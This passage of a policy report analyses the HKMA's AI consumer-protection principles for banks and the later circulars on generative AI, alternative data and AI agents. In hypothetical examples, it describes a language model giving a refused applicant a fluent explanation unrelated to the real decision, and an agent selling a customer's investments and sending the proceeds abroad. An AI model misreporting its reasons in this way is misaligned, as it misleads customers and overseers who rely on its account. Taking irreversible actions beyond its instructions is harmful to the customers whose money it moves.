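2. Take practicable steps to keep data accurate, and keep them no longer than necessary.
3. Use data only for the original purpose or a directly related one, unless the person expressly and voluntarily consents to a new purpose.
4. Take practicable steps to protect data from unauthorised or accidental access, processing, erasure, loss or use.
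5. Make known what kinds of data the organisation holds, how it uses them and what its policies are.
6. Let people request access to their data and correction of errors.

None of these gives a customer the right to an explanation or review of an automated decision. The sixth comes closest, since the loan applicant could use it to obtain her data and correct a wrong income figure, but the bank would not have to tell her how the model used that figure or reconsider its decision. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*, which the law firm last reviewed in December 2024, lists no restrictions on profiling or automated decisions beyond the PDPO's general provisions. By contrast, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, unless they are necessary for a contract,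 authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

The circular therefore adds most to the law in 3(c) and 3(d). Much of 3(b) builds on the first and fifth principles, and a bank would have to comply with the PDPO even without 4(a). Reviews and explanations are new, but customers cannot sue for them. The fraud exemption removes only something the HKMA itself had introduced in 3(d), so it does not change the man's rights under the PDPO.

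### The Ethical Accountability Framework

In 4(a) the HKMA also tells banks to "pay regard to" the PCPD's good practices, which go beyond the law. It names the Ethical Accountability Framework of October 2018 and a leaflet on financial technology. (The PCPD published further guidance on AI in 2021 and 2024.) The Information Accountability Foundation prepared the Framework for the PCPD with comments from about 20 organisations, including the Hong Kong Association of Banks. In the foreword to the PCPD report, Stephen Wong, then the commissioner, wrote that he wanted an ethical standard as well as a legal one because the law relies on telling people in advance how an organisation will use their data, which is difficult when nobody can predict what the analysis will find.

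The Framework sets out three values, "Respectful", "Beneficial" and "Fair", and an ethical data impact assessment for applying them. An organisation first decides whether it needs the assessment. Processing that closely resembles an already assessed project may need no further assessment, and a simpler project may need only an ordinary privacy assessment. A credit model that analyses card transactions would probably need the full assessment. The bank would set out the model's purpose, trace the data and the parties involved, assess the effects on applicants and others, and decide whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. The assessment would include anonymous data, which the PDPO may not cover but which can still affect people. A separate team, such as internal audit, would check that staff carry out these assessments honestly.

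On 3 May 2019 the HKMA encouraged banks to adopt the Framework when developing financial technology, Insurance Business reported. The lawyers Cassidy, Birch and colleagues thought this arguably raised the legal status of the non-binding Framework, because the HKMA was likely to use it when supervising and inspecting banks. In its November circular, the HKMA went further by stating that banks "should" pay regard to the Framework, though they can do so without adopting it.

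This matters for the man with the blocked account because, under the Framework, people should "always" be able to obtain relevant explanations and, if necessary, appeal, with no exception for fraud systems. A bank can consider the Framework and still rely on the exemption in 3(d), but the Framework would be a good reason to explain whatever the bank safely can.

### Consent

Expectation 4(c), that consent should be as clear and understandable as possible, applies only where a bank has to ask for consent. Under the PDPO, this is mainly when the bank wants to use data for a new purpose or for direct marketing. A bank that collects an applicant's income to assess her loan application probably needs no separate consent to have a model assess the application. But if the bank recorded customers' card payments in order to process them, it probably needs consent to use those records to train a model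 that chooses whom to target with insurance offers.

Even a clear request may not lead to informed consent, for the reason Wong gave. Customers may also feel unable to refuse. Under the Code, a bank should not deny basic banking services to someone who refuses consent to marketing uses. But a loan is not obviously a basic service, so borrowers have less protection.

### Enough data but no more

Under 4(b), banks should consider building data protection into products from the start (privacy by design) and holding the least data for the shortest time (data minimisation). For example, an app might calculate a customer's average monthly income and discard the individual payments. Wong (2019) noted in a talk to banks, *Use of Personal Data in the Digital Era*, that the GDPR requires data protection by design, whereas the PDPO does not explicitly mention such tools. Minimisation is not entirely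 optional, however, because the first two Data Protection Principles already prohibit excessive collection and unnecessary retention.

Data minimisation is hard to reconcile with expectation 2(d), under which models should weigh "all relevant variables", and with tests for bias, which require data on group membership. Lam listed it among the principles that conflict with new technologies. Extra data may help someone without payslips show that she can repay. Early deletion also makes decisions harder to review. If a bank erases the data behind a refusal the next day, nobody can properly review the decision a month later.

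A bank can do much to meet both demands by removing each variable in turn before launch and checking whether the model's predictions get noticeably worse. Available data is not necessarily relevant. If the model predicts defaults almost as well without customers' location history, for example, the bank has little reason to collect it.

A bank can often test for bias using data from only a sample of applicants. Suppose 1,000 applicants from each of two groups volunteer their ethnic origin, and the model refuses about 20% of each group. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the two refusal rates is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000), or about 3.5 percentage points. A test of this size would very probably detect a gap of 10 points but could easily miss a gap of 2 points. The bank can keep the answers away from its lending staff and the live model, and delete them after the test. Sampling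 works less well for a small minority, where the bank may not find enough volunteers, or if volunteers differ from other applicants.

The PCPD encourages organisations to anonymise data before advanced processing. Anonymised data is suitable for training models and for many tests, although linking several data sets can reveal who people are. Banks can also use synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real records, but it can reproduce the biases in those records, and banks cannot use it to check how they treated actual applicants. Reviewing a decision requires the real data behind it, so a bank could keep that data for as long as it accepts requests for a review, then delete it unless it needs it for another purpose.

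## How the principles have been applied and extended

The HKMA wrote its 2019 expectations in broad terms and, at the end of the circular, invited the industry to develop worked examples and explore joint work on consumer education. Examples would have helped most where the wording is loosest. A sample refusal letter could have shown how much an applicant should learn under 3(d), and a sample validation report could have shown a small bank how to test a credit model bought from a vendor. But the HKMA set no deadline, and when it described to banks the effects of the principles nearly five years later, it cited no industry examples or joint campaigns.

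That description also contained no enforcement actions, examination findings or complaint figures. Much of the HKMA's contact with individual banks is confidential, so its examiners may have raised the circular in private. Outsiders cannot tell from the HKMA's account how many banks comply. The HKMA is still interested in the subject. According to GRC Report's *Hong Kong Banks Enter 2026 on Solid Footing*, its priorities for 2026 include consumer protection in the use of generative AI (GenAI), which produces new text, images, audio, video or code.

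### Adoption and customer confidence

In its circular of 19 August 2024, *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the HKMA wrote that the 2019 principles had benefited banks and customers, promoted the "healthy development" of BDAI and increased customers' confidence in services that use it. As evidence of healthy development, it cited the "proliferation of use cases" in a May 2024 survey, but it offered no evidence that customers' confidence had increased.

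In the HKMA's *Survey on Consumer Protection in respect of the Use of Big Data*, 28 authorized institutions that mainly serve retail customers reported on their use of big data analytics and AI (BDAI). Of the 28, 21 (75%) used BDAI or planned to, and 11 (39%) used generative AI or planned to. The BDAI use cases fell into ten categories.

| Category | Reported use cases |
|---|---|
| Operational automation and document processing | 20 |
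| Money laundering and fraud detection | 19 |
| Identity authentication and customer checks | 18 |
| Sales and marketing | 13 |
| Customer chatbots | 12 |
| Credit assessment | 8 |
| Controls and monitoring | 8 |
| Human resources | 6 |
| Internal chatbots | 2 |
| Cybersecurity | 1 |

Fraud and money laundering systems, which banks do not have to explain to customers under 3(d), outnumbered credit models by more than two to one. The banks reported only 20 GenAI use cases. Ten were for summarisation and translation, four for coding, and two each for internal chatbots, drafting replies to customers and preparing marketing material. Most GenAI applications were off-the-shelf products from outside vendors.

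These figures show that BDAI was common in retail banking by 2024, but not that the principles caused this. The HKMA published no earlier figures alongside them, and it had no comparison group of similar banks without such principles. Banks in many other places also adopted AI in these years. Even if the principles did speed up adoption, that adoption might not have been healthy, since banks could have expanded their use of BDAI because the principles required little of them. The survey provides no evidence about confidence, because the HKMA surveyed banks and not customers, and its published summary covers only adoption, plans and use cases.

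The HKMA's claim is still plausible. Banks had asked for guiding principles partly to reassure customers, and a compliance department may approve a project more readily if it knows what the regulator expects.

Later figures show further growth in banks' use of AI but don't identify the cause. In *Transformation of Hong Kong's Banking Sector under "Fintech 2025"* (2025), Eddie Yue, the HKMA's chief executive, wrote that 75% of surveyed banks had integrated AI into their operations, up from 59% in 2022. This figure is not comparable with the 75% from 2024, which included banks that only had plans to use AI. Yue attributed the uptake of AI to the HKMA's research and training. He also credited "supervisory guidance" with helping the wider campaign for financial technology, but did not name the 2019 principles. In September 2026, 香港中通社 reported that Yue said the next challenge was to expand the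 use of AI in a way that customers and regulators would trust.

Banks already hold some of the evidence that could test the HKMA's claim, because under 3(c) customers can ask them to review decisions. Suppose a bank's model refuses 10,000 loan applications, 100 applicants ask for a review and 30 of them succeed. The bank would know that the model had made at least 30 mistakes, but it would know little about the other 9,900 refusals, because people who ask for a review may have stronger cases than those who do not. If staff also reviewed a random sample of the 9,900, the bank could estimate how many customers were wrongly refused but never asked for a review. Such figures, published for several banks over several years, would be far better evidence of the circular's effect than a count of use cases.

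### The GenAI circular of August 2024

Banks still used GenAI mostly internally in 2024, but the HKMA expected it to spread to customer chatbots, personalised products, targeted marketing and automated investment advice. Since the HKMA regards GenAI as a subfield of BDAI, it extended all of the 2019 principles to customer-facing GenAI. It added further principles because these models are hard to explain and can "hallucinate", or produce realistic output that is false, incomplete or irrelevant. For example, a chatbot might tell a borrower that she can repay early without a fee when her contract includes one.

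The HKMA now expects banks to define the scope of each customer-facing application so that nobody uses it in unintended areas. The 2019 circular does not include this expectation, and a conventional credit model hardly needs it because the model can only score credit applicants. A general-purpose language model will try to answer almost any question, so a chatbot meant for card enquiries may also recommend an investment fund unless the bank prevents it. The HKMA also expects an appropriate committee to consider how the application could affect customers.

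During the early stage of deployment, the HKMA wants a "human-in-the-loop", a person who retains control of the decision-making and makes sure that the output is accurate and not misleading. This goes beyond the validation and reviews in 1(d), and it is expensive for a busy chatbot. If the chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day and an employee needs a minute to check each answer, the bank needs about 21 employees working eight-hour days to check them all.

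Banks therefore have a strong incentive to declare the early stage over, and the HKMA does not specify when it ends. A bank could base the decision on a test. If staff check 3,000 randomly chosen answers and find no serious errors, the bank can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below about 0.1%. At 10,000 answers a day, that could still mean up to about ten serious errors daily. A bank might accept this for questions about opening hours but should not for questions about loan terms.

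The opt-out fills a larger gap, because neither 2(e) nor 3(c) lets a customer insist on a human decision. Under the 2024 circular, customers should be able to opt out of GenAI during the early stage and request human intervention in its decisions, "at their discretion as far as practicable". A bank that cannot offer an opt-out should provide a channel for reviews, though the HKMA again does not require a human reviewer. The HKMA will also accept other measures with the same effect as an opt-out.

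The HKMA's guidance on bias in GenAI covers more customers than 2(a) of its 2019 circular, which leaves out age and nationality groups. GenAI output should not unfairly disadvantage "any customers or groups of customers". To prevent this, the HKMA suggests using representative training data, making corrections during validation, and anonymising certain categories of data. A bank that anonymises data on group membership should test for bias first, since the test depends on that data.

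The new disclosure principle adds less. Banks already had to tell customers about the technology and its risks under 3(a), and should now also explain the purpose and limitations of a GenAI model. The HKMA names lack of explainability as a risk of GenAI but does not explain how banks can satisfy "no black-box excuse" when they use it. When a loan is refused, a language model can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with how the decision was made. A bank that passed this explanation on would seem to comply with 3(d) while misinforming the customer. It would be safer to let a simpler model make the decision and use GenAI only to put the recorded reasons into plain language.

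For personal data, the HKMA refers banks to two newer PCPD publications, the "Guidance on the Ethical Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence" (August 2021) and the "Model Personal Data Protection Framework" (June 2024). The law firm HSF Kramer describes the 2021 guidance as voluntary, though the underlying privacy law is mandatory. The guidance retains the values of respect, benefit and fairness from the PCPD's 2018 framework and adds seven principles, including human oversight and transparency. These references update the 2019 circular more than they extend it, because the HKMA introduced its original list of PCPD documents with "including, among others", which left room for later guidance.

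The 2024 additions apply only to customer-facing GenAI, so a customer's protection depends partly on the type of software. A customer may be able to opt out of using a GenAI chatbot to ask about card fees, but if a conventional machine-learning model refuses her a mortgage, only the 2019 expectations apply. It is also unclear what counts as customer-facing. If a loan officer decides after reading a GenAI summary of the application, the customer never deals with the software, but an error in the summary could lead the officer to refuse the loan. Under the risk-based approach, a bank would have good reason to give her the same safeguards.

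The HKMA also encourages banks to use AI to protect customers, for example by identifying people who are vulnerable or may need a product explained more fully, and by warning customers about risky transactions. Targeted marketing uses much the same techniques. A model that identifies customers struggling with debt could help a bank offer them advice or sell them another loan, so the bank would need to control who can use the results.

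Banks can try out such ideas in the GenA.I. Sandbox, a controlled testing environment that the HKMA runs with Cyberport, a technology hub. Participants get feedback from supervisors and free computing power. Yue wrote that this helps them verify accuracy, explainability, consistency and security before they commit to an investment, but he did not mention fairness. On 31 October 2025 the HKMA sent every authorized institution a letter, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2025), announcing a report on practical lessons from the trials. With this report, the HKMA provided some of the practical guidance it had invited the industry to develop in 2019.

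### Stricter rules for alternative data

On 26 March 2026, the HKMA issued a further circular, *Consumer Protection in the Use of Alternative Data*. Traditional credit data consists mainly of debts and repayments recorded by credit reference agencies. Alternative data comes from outside those agencies' standard reports and includes utility payments, online purchases, social media activity, location and mobile phone use. It can help someone who has never borrowed, such as a recent graduate who has paid phone and electricity bills on time for three years. It also gives a bank a much more intimate view of its customers.

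The circular covers banking operations in general, with credit assessment as the main example. Its four areas resemble those in the 2019 principles, and it keeps the risk-based approach, but several of its expectations are firmer.

| Subject | 2019 circular | Alternative data circular |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Clear and understandable where a bank has to ask, 4(c) | Explicit, before the bank collects or uses the data |
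| Models | "Appropriate" explainability, 1(b) | "Highly interpretable" |
| Explanations to customers | On request and where appropriate, with an exemption for fraud systems, 3(d) | Banks can explain decisions, with no stated exemption |
| Data minimisation | Banks "consider" it, 4(b) | Banks collect only adequate and necessary data |
| Bias | Compliance with discrimination law, 2(a) | Testing and correction of unfair biases or "disparate impacts" |
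| Checks | Continuing reviews at no set interval, 1(d) | Compliance audits at least once a year |
| Data vendors and staff | No specific expectation | Due diligence, formal contracts and regular training |

Under the consent rule, a bank that wants to examine a loan applicant's online purchases should now obtain her explicit agreement first, whether or not the privacy law requires it. The HKMA does not address whether the bank may reject her if she declines. An applicant with no credit history may have little real choice, since the alternative data could be her only way to qualify. Her consent also does not cover the friends and relatives whose information appears in her text messages and social connections, both of which the HKMA mentions as possible data sources.

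"Highly interpretable" is a more demanding standard than "appropriate level of explainability", although the HKMA defines neither. A scorecard that awards points for punctual utility payments would clearly meet the stricter standard. A neural network that combines thousands of signals from a phone probably would not, even if the bank used a second model to approximate how it works. Ruling out such networks has a drawback, because the HKMA notes that machine learning can make alternative data more useful by finding correlations across many sources. A bank could compromise by using a complex model during development to discover which data predict repayment, then building a simple scorecard from the few best variables. The scorecard would be somewhat less accurate, but the bank could tell applicants exactly what counted against them.

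The phrase "disparate impacts" suggests a wider version of the ban on indirect discrimination. For example, a model that gives higher scores to customers who have spent many years with the same phone company would tend to give lower scores to recent immigrants, a group the race law does not specifically protect. The HKMA does not specify which groups banks should compare or how large a gap should concern them, so fairness remains difficult to define.

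Read literally, the 2026 circular conflicts with 3(d) of the 2019 circular, which exempts fraud systems from explanations. Banks often use a customer's location to spot suspicious payments, and the HKMA lists location as an example of alternative data. The 2026 circular would therefore require a bank to obtain explicit consent for this use and be able to explain the resulting decisions. The HKMA probably did not intend to abolish the exemption, since it wrote the 2026 principles mainly with credit assessment in mind and also refers banks back to the 2019 circular. It would help if the HKMA confirmed this.

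The 2019 circular was still in use in March 2026, when the HKMA reminded banks that combine alternative data with AI to consult it, along with the GenAI circular and the High-level Principles. A bank whose GenAI chatbot collects loan applications for a model that scores utility payments would therefore have to work from four circulars.

### AI agents and the ART framework

On 15 October 2026, as the second round of sandbox trials finished testing, the HKMA announced the "ART" framework, named for accountability, resilience and trust. *Hong Kong and Singapore step up AI push in financial services* (Cheng, 2026) described its purpose as promoting responsible adoption of AI in banking. *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI* (卢, 2026) reported that more than 60% of the use cases in the second round explored AI agents. Arthur Yuen, the HKMA's deputy chief executive, said the framework would give banks a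 clear foundation for developing and deploying AI responsibly, and linked it to clear responsibilities, resilient operations and effective human oversight.

It is unclear whether ART replaces, amends or leaves in place the 2019 circular. 卢 reported the framework's aims without mentioning the circular. Both texts cover accountability, the circular's first area, but that does not show that one supersedes the other. The HKMA had told banks to consult the circular less than seven months earlier, so a cautious bank would keep following it unless the HKMA withdrew it.

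The HKMA has also published a discussion paper on governing AI agents. According to Contestability, the discussion paper sets out preliminary views, creates no new obligations and does not modify or interpret existing ones. The discussion paper therefore leaves the 2019 expectations unchanged, but it does not settle the effect of ART. Its proposals include disclosure to customers, human assistance and review, and traceability.

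AI agents make some of the 2019 expectations harder to apply. Under 3(c), customers can request a review of a decision, but an agent may take dozens of small steps before it reaches a result. If an agent misreads an instruction, sells a customer's investments and transfers the proceeds abroad, a review a week later may establish what went wrong without recovering the money. A bank would do better to require a person's approval before an agent takes such actions, but 2(e) mentions manual intervention only in lending.

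In a response to the discussion paper, Kerry Thornhill proposed that banks give customers a short account of what an agent did and the main reason for it, along with a way to reach a person. The bank would record separately whether it had resolved the customer's objection, whether the original reason still held, and its final decision. These records would make a review under 3(c) easier to check. Contestability acknowledges that no bank has deployed the proposal and that nobody has measured its cost.

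On 2 November the HKMA launched Project SAGE, which will study AI agents in shopping, corporate treasury and payments between machines, along with safeguards for their identity and authority, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (2026). Hong Kong's Financial Secretary, Paul Chan, said the same day that agents can carry out tasks but financial institutions keep the regulatory responsibility (Now財經台, 2026). The 2019 circular applies the same rule to a bank's own systems. But a shopping agent may belong to the customer and come from a technology company that the HKMA does not supervise. If it overspends, the bank may only have processed a payment that the customer appeared to have authorised, and the 2019 expectations do not address who should bear the loss.
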